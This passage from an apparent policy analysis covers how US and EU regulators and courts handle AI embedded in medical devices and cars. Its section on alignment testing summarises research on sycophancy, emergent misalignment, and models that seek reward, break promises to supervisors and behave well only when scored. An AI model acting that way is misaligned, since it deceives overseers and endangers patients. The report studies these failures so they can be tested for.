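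Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so Illinois's therapy law and California's vehicle permits remained in force when Trump signed the executive order. The order is also a poor fit for Utah, which has loosened its rules instead of tightening them. The law firm Quarles nevertheless considers it unresolved whether states or a uniform federal system will decide who may authorise AI prescribing, and it warns pharmacies that operate nationally about relying on one state's permission.

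In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal AI law. It opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules and wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their areas of expertise. Under that plan, the FDA and NHTSA would keep their powers and become more important.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes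 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On a plain reading, that draft would not affect most of the state measures described above. Utah's pilots, California's permits and Illinois's therapy law all concern how people use a finished product, not how a developer trains a model. But the draft could stop a state from requiring a developer to test its model for problems such as a tendency to flatter patients, even though the FDA does not require this testing.

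In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader plan that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If "AI laws" meant any law that singles out AI, Illinois's law would be at risk, while Pennsylvania could probably still rely on its ordinary ban on practising medicine without a licence. The power to block a model could also affect devices that the FDA has already cleared. If a developer retired the version inside the insulin adviser and the government blocked its successor, the product maker would have no model to use, so the FDA ought to have a say in the timing.

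None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse. The best argument for an override is that a small product maker cannot follow 50 sets of rules, and that national agencies with specialist staff are better placed to judge a device or a car. But those agencies have left important questions open. The FDA has not said whether Doctronic needs its authorisation, and NHTSA has no test of driving competence. An override that took effect immediately would remove the states' rules before any federal rule replaced them.

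The Safety Act already offers a better template for an AI law. It bars states from setting different standards only when a federal standard is in force, and only for the aspect of performance that the federal standard covers. A similar clause would let California keep its conditions on driverless cars until NHTSA had its own driving test, and would give companies that want uniform rules a reason to press the agency to finish one.

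## Whether domain regulators can evaluate alignment properties

Even if the FDA and NHTSA resolved every question about which agency regulates what, they could still miss a model update that made an insulin adviser slightly too willing to agree with patients. A regulator can respond to such a change only if someone measures it.

### Five properties and the tests that reach them

To test a general disposition, someone has to turn it into behaviour that testers can count. Five dispositions matter most in medical devices and cars:

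- Honesty about uncertainty means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers can collect every answer that the model gives as "80 percent sure" and check whether about 80 percent are correct.
- Resistance to flattery means that the model keeps to a correct answer when the user wants a different one. Testers can ask a question neutrally, ask it again with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and compare the error rates. Researchers call the failure sycophancy.
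- Staying in scope means that the model keeps to the tasks its instructions allow, even late in a long conversation.
- Deferring to human checks means that the model passes a decision to the clinician or driver when it should, and tells them about its own failures.
- Consistency means that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

The table sets these properties beside the ten benchmark elements in the FDA's discussion paper and NHTSA's current tools.

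| Property | FDA's proposed benchmark elements | What NHTSA has instead | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty | Expressing uncertainty | Power to treat a dangerous false statement as a defect, after the event | Honesty on subjects outside the test set |
| Resistance to flattery | Parts of two elements: emotional manipulation (staying within scope) and false reassurance (recognising emergencies) | Nothing specific | Polite disagreement that continues for weeks with the same user |
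| Staying in scope | Staying within scope | Limits on where exempted driverless vehicles may operate | What a car's assistant does when the driver argues |
| Deferring to human checks | Expressing uncertainty; planning and acting | Research on handovers between driver and driving system | Whether the model conceals a mistake that a check would catch |
| Consistency | Robustness to repeated and rephrased questions | Crash reports; research on independent trip recorders | Whether good behaviour depends on the model expecting a score |

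The FDA's list has no separate element for flattery. A manufacturer could show that its device withstands angry users and sends people with chest pain to hospital, yet never test whether the device gives in to a calm patient who makes a plausible but wrong argument. The gap is wider at NHTSA. The research it described to Congress in March 2026 includes warning indicators, controls and what passengers need to know, but no project on what a voice assistant tells the driver.

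Flattery can also look like good care. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. An agreeable model may list unlikely ways this could happen and then comfort the patient, which feeds the disorder. A skilled therapist would instead help the patient discover that the feared outcome does not follow. Someone scoring the conversation for empathy might give the model high marks, and only a specialist would know that it should fail. This is a good reason for a medical regulator to have input into the tests.

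### Agreement with false medical requests

A model can answer a factual question correctly and still write the opposite if a user asks for it. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this in *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), using 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The five models could match the names almost perfectly. The researchers then sent requests that treated the two names as different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied 47 times. The larger Llama 3 model refused most often, but only 21 times.

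The models refused far more often when the researchers told them that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts about the drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason. The smaller Llama model also started to refuse, but in 33 cases it refused without explaining that the two drugs were the same.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 300 of these requests, each paired with a clear refusal. Of 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 before the training and all 100 after it. It also improved on similar trick questions about singers, writers and places, so it had not just learned a list of drug names.

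The fine-tuned models then became too cautious. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests and the Llama model with 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous, since a patient who got no answer to one valid question in four would soon stop using the insulin adviser, and the FDA proposes to count needless refusals as failures. But the sample is tiny, so GPT-4o-mini's true refusal rate could be from about 9 to 49 percent.

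The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably refuse such simple misleading requests more often. The study is still useful for deciding what to test. All five models would have scored well on a test of drug names. Testing GPT-4o without the extra instructions would have been just as misleading about a product that included them, because the model refused none of the requests without them and nearly all with them. But the reminder about drug names worked because the researchers knew in advance which fact the model would need. The maker of the insulin adviser cannot write a reminder for every mistaken belief a patient might have.

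### How far the effects of training spread

Fine-tuning by a product maker can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on plausible-sounding but harmful medical advice. They then asked open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave harmful or hostile answers up to 40 percent of the time, and nearly all their answers were coherent.

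Researchers at OpenAI produced the same effect that year with wrong advice on several subjects, including health and car maintenance. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with the misbehaviour. A few hundred correct examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

No serious device maker would train a model entirely on bad advice, so a few mistakes among the insulin company's 20,000 sample conversations are unlikely to have this effect. But the experiments suggest a simple precaution, which is to ask the fine-tuned model some questions unrelated to diabetes and compare its answers with the original model's. The FDA would choose its benchmark elements to suit the device's intended use, so a test plan based on them might leave such questions out.

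Good behaviour seems to spread less easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test without improving its results on separate audits.

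That last result should concern any agency that publishes its tests. A maker could fine-tune its device on conversations resembling the FDA's test conversations and pass, while patients who raised slightly different problems noticed no improvement. Keeping the exact questions secret would not prevent this if the maker could guess what kind of questions to expect. The FDA would need a second set of tests that differed in form as well as wording.

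In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a developer's finding that its model resists flattery in general conversation is weak evidence of how the model will treat a frightened patient. The FDA would have to see tests of the finished adviser, and it could not assume that good results on questions about insulin would hold for questions about blood pressure tablets.

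### Good behaviour that depends on the score

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model by rewarding outputs that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developer intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

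Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure of interest is

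S = P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

A model that ignored both preferences would score about zero, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would score below zero. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time in the first condition and 24 percent in the second, so S was 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, so S was 78 points. In a separate experiment, training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

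The experiments show that the tendency can grow during ordinary training without anyone intending it. However, these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. Most of the tasks involved writing code, and none involved patients or drivers. The results therefore do not show that a model in a current device behaves this way.

A regulator's benchmark also scores a model's answers, so a model that pursued high scores would make the insulin adviser do very well on the FDA's test. Those results would be poor evidence of how it treats patients when nobody is scoring its answers. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and repeating or rephrasing the questions, as the FDA suggests, would not reveal the problem if the model tried to score well on every version.

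The researchers could detect it because they had copies of the model that they could retrain. The insulin company reaches its model over a network and cannot retrain it, and the FDA normally receives only what the company sends, so neither could repeat the experiment without the developer's help.

### The case for judging only the product

Medical boards license doctors based on examination results and supervised practice, without knowing how a doctor's brain works, and remove the licence if the doctor proves unsafe. Several proposals would treat clinical AI the same way, and they are the best answer to the complaint that the FDA never examines the model's internal workings.

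Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether it was time to license AI. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board oversee licensing. One of their reasons is that one company may train the model, another fine-tune it and a third extend it, with no clear accountability among them. Licensing the finished system would avoid having to work out which company caused each behaviour.

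Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed plan in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialist examination. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, with clinicians reviewing a set number of cases. If it did well, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting, perhaps taking histories and suggesting next steps but not prescribing alone. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department to run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

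Bergman criticised the White House's plan for voluntary model reviews because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The drug-name experiment supports this view, since GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on the instructions around it. A product maker can also add checks that do not depend on the model behaving well. According to Innolitics, the therapy company Limbic has a product called Unpacked that screens each message before the model receives it and checks each draft reply before the patient hears it. A supervising clinician gets safety alerts in real time. Limbic can swap the underlying model, so a regulator could learn more from testing these checks than from studying any one model.

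The FDA's competency-based approach already moves in this direction, and Innolitics reports that the agency's discussion paper cites the JAMA plan. Covington concludes that the FDA does not intend to set a separate evidence standard for generative devices. A maker could therefore submit tests for flattery as ordinary performance evidence, without a new legal category for alignment.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Language models were already getting passing marks on such questions in 2023, so the examination would keep out few current models, and nearly all the protection would come from the supervised period. A doctor's character also rarely changes suddenly, whereas a developer may replace its model several times during a two-year licence. And a model that gives in to patients too easily would affect every clinic that uses it, while a doctor with the same fault affects only one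 practice.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create a board of technologists and clinicians to license clinical AI by class and degree of autonomy. The board would have to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, which leaves little time to watch a system at work. It would also need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI systems may do, which would make it hard to tighten the limits after discovering a dangerous tendency.

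### What product tests miss

Critics of relying on product tests agree that behaviour is what matters, but they object that a regulator sees only a small sample of it and that some dispositions appear only in circumstances nobody thought to test. Suppose the insulin adviser keeps to the table with ordinary patients but defers to anyone who claims to be a nurse. If the test simulates only ordinary patients, the adviser will pass no matter how many conversations the company runs. The developer's staff may know about this weakness from testing the model in another field, but nothing obliges them to tell the FDA.

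Access to the model would also allow tests that nobody can perform through a finished product, so a regulator that deals only with the product maker cannot run them. With such access, OpenAI's researchers looked for internal signs of the misbehaviour that bad advice had caused, and sometimes found them in models that still passed their behavioural tests. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader.

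But developers have full access to their models and still miss problems. OpenAI could run any test it liked on a GPT-4o update, yet it released the update and later withdrew it for flattering users. Nobody can yet read a model's dispositions reliably from its weights. Drug regulators also tolerate some ignorance. They approve medicines whose rarest side effects appear only after many thousands of people have taken them, and they rely on later reports to detect those effects.

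Whether a domain regulator can evaluate an alignment property depends on the property and on how often the model violates it. The FDA could judge honesty about uncertainty, resistance to flattery, scope and deference reasonably well from the finished product, as long as failures are common enough to appear in tests or reviewed conversations. It would do this better than a general AI laboratory because it knows which errors hurt patients. Good test results are much weaker evidence that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing, because a model that behaves differently when tested could still pass. They are also weak evidence against rare failures whose triggers only the developer knows. NHTSA could in principle judge a car's assistant in the same way as the FDA, but it has not written a test and has no power to require one before sale.

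### Staff and access

The FDA has more relevant resources and experience than NHTSA. Its device centre runs laboratories that study how to evaluate medical AI, and its reviewers have long experience with AI devices, though almost none with generative ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency gave breakthrough designation in March 2026 to a generative AI application for patients from the company RecovryAI. The designation brings closer contact between developers and reviewers during development, so reviewers can gain some experience before they have to decide on such a product.

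NHTSA's research on AI is still introductory, although the agency has presented work on functional safety and its autumn 2025 research meeting covered ways to train and validate AI. The agency has no routine access to the models in cars outside of investigations.

It is hard to find out how many people at either agency could design or run a test for flattery in a language model. Both agencies lost staff in the federal job cuts of early 2025. The FDA soon asked some of its dismissed device reviewers to come back. The Financial Times reported that the cuts at NHTSA fell disproportionately on the small team responsible for automated vehicles. Losing a few people from a team that small can determine whether the agency does any testing of its own.

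The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the best access to new models of any federal body. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In principle, CAISI could examine a new version of Grok before Tesla's customers use it.

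*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has run the centre since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why.

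In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others expected it to gain influence and money. For the FDA, secrecy may be the more immediate problem. A company can challenge a decision about its device, and reviewers who relied on an unpublished CAISI test might have to defend a finding the company had never seen.

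The centre's work also focuses more on national security than on patients or drivers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directs it to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for a federal role by citing the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, none of which would help CAISI recognise an unsafe reply about insulin.

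In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials completed it by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has kept the framework private and that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Device makers could make a similar complaint, since they cannot tell whether the reviews cover anything relevant to their products.

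Groups with different politics want CAISI to grow. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) calls on Congress to give CAISI more money and more influence over other agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version with specialist staff and its own secure computers. Both proposals would help with the hardest tests, but a larger centre devoted to weapons and hacking would still not test the behaviour that concerns the FDA.

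### The auditors in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised independent audits and controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. The government announced no means of enforcement.

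In December the companies agreed that by the end of 2026 each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

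The accord matters to product makers because the six companies include the developers of Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An auditor with access to a developer's staff could find out whether the developer tests for flattery before every release and whether managers have ignored bad results. But an auditor who checks a company's controls may never test a model, and an auditor who does test models may know nothing about diabetes. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, which gives an auditor some reason to avoid a conclusion that would delay a release.

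None of the December deadlines requires a company to send audit results to the FDA, NHTSA or the device makers and carmakers that use its models. Nvidia has built on a model from Alibaba, which did not sign the accord. The accord would be more useful to domain regulators if auditors recorded results separately for each version of a model and the developer put them in the confidential master file that the FDA has proposed. This would take little extra work because the auditors would already have done the audits.

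### A central body for the model and a domain regulator for the product

A central body such as CAISI could examine the model with the access that the harder tests require, while the FDA or NHTSA judges the finished product. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, already does something similar for glucose measurement. It sells frozen human serum with a precisely known glucose content, which laboratories use to check their methods, while the FDA decides whether a glucose meter is accurate enough for patients.

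For a language model, information would have to pass in both directions. The central body would need to know which replies are dangerous in medicine or in a car before it could write useful tests, and the domain regulator would need results detailed enough to help it design its own tests. The table lists the minimum they would have to exchange.

| Information | Who sends it | Who needs it | Purpose |
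|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and filters in the test | Central body | Regulator and product maker | Confirm that the product uses the model that the central body tested |
| Failure rate for each property, number of conversations, and known triggers | Central body | Regulator | Choose which weaknesses to probe in the product |
| Anything that got worse since the last version | Central body | Regulator and product maker | Decide whether to delay an update |
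| Properties that nobody tested | Central body | Regulator | Avoid mistaking silence for a good result |
| Intended users and the most harmful kinds of reply | Regulator | Central body | Make the model tests resemble real use |
| Failures in product tests and in use, by model version | Regulator | Central body | Look for the same fault in other products |

Suppose the central body finds that an update to the model in the insulin adviser gives in to a persistent user in 6 percent of test disputes, up from 2 percent. It warns the FDA and the insulin company before the developer retires the old version. The company then repeats the tests with its own instructions and filters in place. If the adviser still follows the table, the company can adopt the update. If not, it can show the developer the results and ask for more time. NHTSA would receive the same warning. It could not stop the carmaker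 from using the new version, but it could ask how the assistant answers when a driver insists that the car can manage the motorway alone.

Reports from domain regulators to the central body could be just as valuable. If the FDA learned that patients were talking the adviser into higher doses, it could report the model version to the central body, which might find the same weakness in a dozen other products. At present each regulator would see only its own cases.

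The most serious obstacle is that CAISI's access depends on agreements with developers, who could stop cooperating or object to CAISI sharing its results. Trade secrets also limit what it could share, and some of its security findings may be classified. Agencies struggle to share information even in an emergency. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. In the European Union, the companies that certify devices likewise cannot ask the AI Office what it knows about a model.

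For medical devices, the FDA's proposed master file could solve part of the problem. The developer could authorise CAISI to add its results, and FDA reviewers could read them without revealing them to the device maker. The device maker would still need its own summary of known weaknesses. NHTSA has nothing similar and would need a separate agreement.

One objection to two layers of testing is that each agency might assume the other had checked. The list of untested properties would reduce this risk, but only if reviewers read it. A shared centre makes more sense than a separate FDA laboratory for testing models, provided that the centre has stable funding and publishes its methods. Its own laboratory would let the FDA control its priorities and avoid depending on a centre with no permanent director, but NHTSA and the regulators of aircraft and banks would need laboratories too. They would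 all test the same few models and compete for the same few specialists.

Nobody knows yet whether tests of a model predict how products built on it will behave. If alignment training generalises as poorly as Lindsey suggests, such tests may be weak predictors. The FDA and CAISI could find out fairly cheaply by choosing one model that several device makers already use, measuring how easily it gives in when users disagree with it, and then testing each finished device with the same kind of disagreement. If the devices' failures were unrelated to the model's own results, the money would be better spent on more product tests.

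## Who is liable when an embedded model causes harm

If no test catches the fault in the insulin adviser's update, no one may examine it thoroughly until a patient is harmed and a lawsuit follows. State law governs most such suits in the United States. The prospect of paying damages for poor validation gives companies a reason to test beforehand. The strength of that reason depends on whom the patient can sue and whether federal law blocks the claim.

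### Claims against the product maker

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked pump. A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, even if it is built as planned. Failure to warn means the maker omitted a warning users needed. Many states impose strict liability for at least some of these defects, so an injured patient need not prove carelessness in those cases. The patient can also sue for negligence, for example if the company released an update without testing it.

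A manufacturing-defect claim hardly fits a generative model, because the model has no single correct reply to depart from. In *The Warning Label*, a newsletter that sells forecasts, scenarica argues that these cases will therefore depend on how often the model gives dangerous advice across thousands of similar conversations. If so, the maker's test records become central evidence. An insulin company could give the jury a failure rate if it had tested the update, but would otherwise have to explain why it hadn't.

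In a design-defect case, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Plaintiffs usually have to pay engineers to propose one. The insulin patient could instead point to the previous version of the model, which repeated the dose from the table. The company might reply that the old version was worse in other ways, or that the developer had withdrawn it.

Warnings may protect the company less than it expects. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor, who then advises the patient. A court might refuse to apply the rule here because the AI adviser talks to the patient every day with no doctor in between.

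### Claims against doctors, hospitals and drivers

A doctor commits malpractice by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would. A doctor who set the wrong maximum dose or ignored repeated alerts about low glucose could be liable, but one who set a sound treatment plan and never saw the conversations probably would not be. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as adopting a tool without checking it. Strict product liability seldom applies to hospitals because courts generally treat them as service providers.

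Drivers are liable if they fail to supervise a system that needs supervision. Their carelessness can also reduce what they recover from a carmaker for their own injuries. In most states, an injured driver who was mostly to blame gets nothing.

### The model developer as a component maker

Many states follow some version of a rule that makes a component supplier liable if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Under this rule, a company that sells ordinary valves does not have to study every machine that contains one.

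The developer would argue that a more agreeable model is not defective, since most people prefer it, and that the developer did not help design the adviser. The patient would reply that a model that endorses false claims under pressure is defective in any use. Both arguments are plausible, and few courts have considered them. The developer's contract may require the insulin company to cover the developer's losses, but it cannot bind a patient who never agreed to it.

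The nearest American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, explain that the ruling treats the app as a product only to the extent that the alleged defect lies in its design. The judge also let the mother proceed against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

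At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective. The case later settled, and scenarica reports that by August 2026 no American appellate court had decided whether a chatbot's answer is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products, had not left committee.

Several pending cases could produce a ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs complain of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", so they are treating the kind of fault found in the insulin adviser's update as a design defect. In July Scott Winters sued OpenAI for negligence and unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that ChatGPT had told him to keep resting and had dismissed his symptoms hours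 before doctors found large blood clots in his lungs. OpenAI replied that its terms warn users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance.

In another suicide case, Google makes the serious argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Nobody designs each reply, but the developer chooses how to train the model and whether to release a version that flatters users. A court can judge those choices without treating each reply as a separate product.

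### When federal law blocks the suit

Federal law sometimes overrides state-law claims, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. The federal medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter burst in a coronary artery could not sue the maker under state law for a design or label that the FDA had approved. The catheter had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and the maker needed permission for any design change that affected safety. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

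In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a suit over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance proceed, mainly because the FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to an older device and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. A 510(k) device can still gain some protection from such suits if the FDA has set specific requirements for that type of device.

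Because UpDoc has 510(k) clearance rather than premarket approval, it is probably open to lawsuits that premarket approval would block. A product the FDA never reviews has no approval to rely on. The newsletter describes a regulator as armour for industry, and lighter review does protect makers less. If the FDA accepted less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring, makers would save money at first but might face more lawsuits later. Many would probably still take the quicker route.

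Even premarket approval might not protect a device maker from liability if the model's developer replaced the model. A patient harmed by an unauthorised version could argue that the maker was selling a device the FDA had never approved.

The Safety Act gives carmakers less protection, because meeting a federal standard does not exempt them from liability under state common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the claim would have undermined federal regulators' plan to let carmakers choose among several restraint systems while the public got used to them. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a minivan seat with only a lap belt, because preserving the choice the standard gave carmakers between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt was not a significant federal objective.

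No federal standard covers driving software or voice assistants, so carmakers have little basis for arguing that federal law pre-empts lawsuits over them. If NHTSA writes a standard for driving software that leaves carmakers any choice, its stated reasons for doing so could decide later lawsuits.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that needs constant supervision, in Key Largo, Florida. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

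In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled separately.

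Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the victims were bystanders, which is unusual in Autopilot cases. If McGee had sued, his 67 percent share of the blame would have barred him from compensation in most states.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Many of these arguments concern validation, because Autopilot could steer as specified and still be unsafe if drivers stopped watching the road.

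Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden Autopilot, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that the missing features were not standard, that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety technology at all.

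Their point about the accelerator is strong and helps explain why the jury put most of the blame on McGee. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because a company cannot judge what precautions a new kind of system needs by looking at older cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

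Tesla developed Autopilot itself, so the jury did not have to divide blame between a carmaker and a model developer. The case still matters for voice assistants because the business groups argue that drivers already knew they had to supervise the car. That defence would be much harder to make if the car's own assistant had just confirmed that the car could drive on the motorway unsupervised.

### The European Union's new liability rules

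The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. Under the directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the injured person does not have to prove fault.

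If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product maker or the component maker. Whichever company pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. The directive also treats some connected services as components, such as a voice assistant that controls a product. Companies cannot limit what they owe the injured person by contract, nor can they make an otherwise defective product safe by adding a warning.

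Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, which includes another company's updates that they have authorised or consented to. If an insulin company built its adviser on a model that another company updates remotely, it would probably count as controlling those updates, even if it did not know about a particular one.

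The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

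In its defence, the developer could still argue that the defect came from the adviser's design or the insulin company's instructions, for example because the company let the model discuss doses freely. It might also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a remedy telling readers to leave horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The comparison is imperfect, because the adviser's software generates a reply to one patient about their dose rather than printing fixed text.

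Open models are a partial exception. If someone supplies free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, only the company that builds it into a product is liable. A product maker that switched to such a model to avoid forced updates might therefore have no developer to share liability with.

The rules take effect through national law, and not every country is ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, though a product whose model has changed enough might count as a new product.

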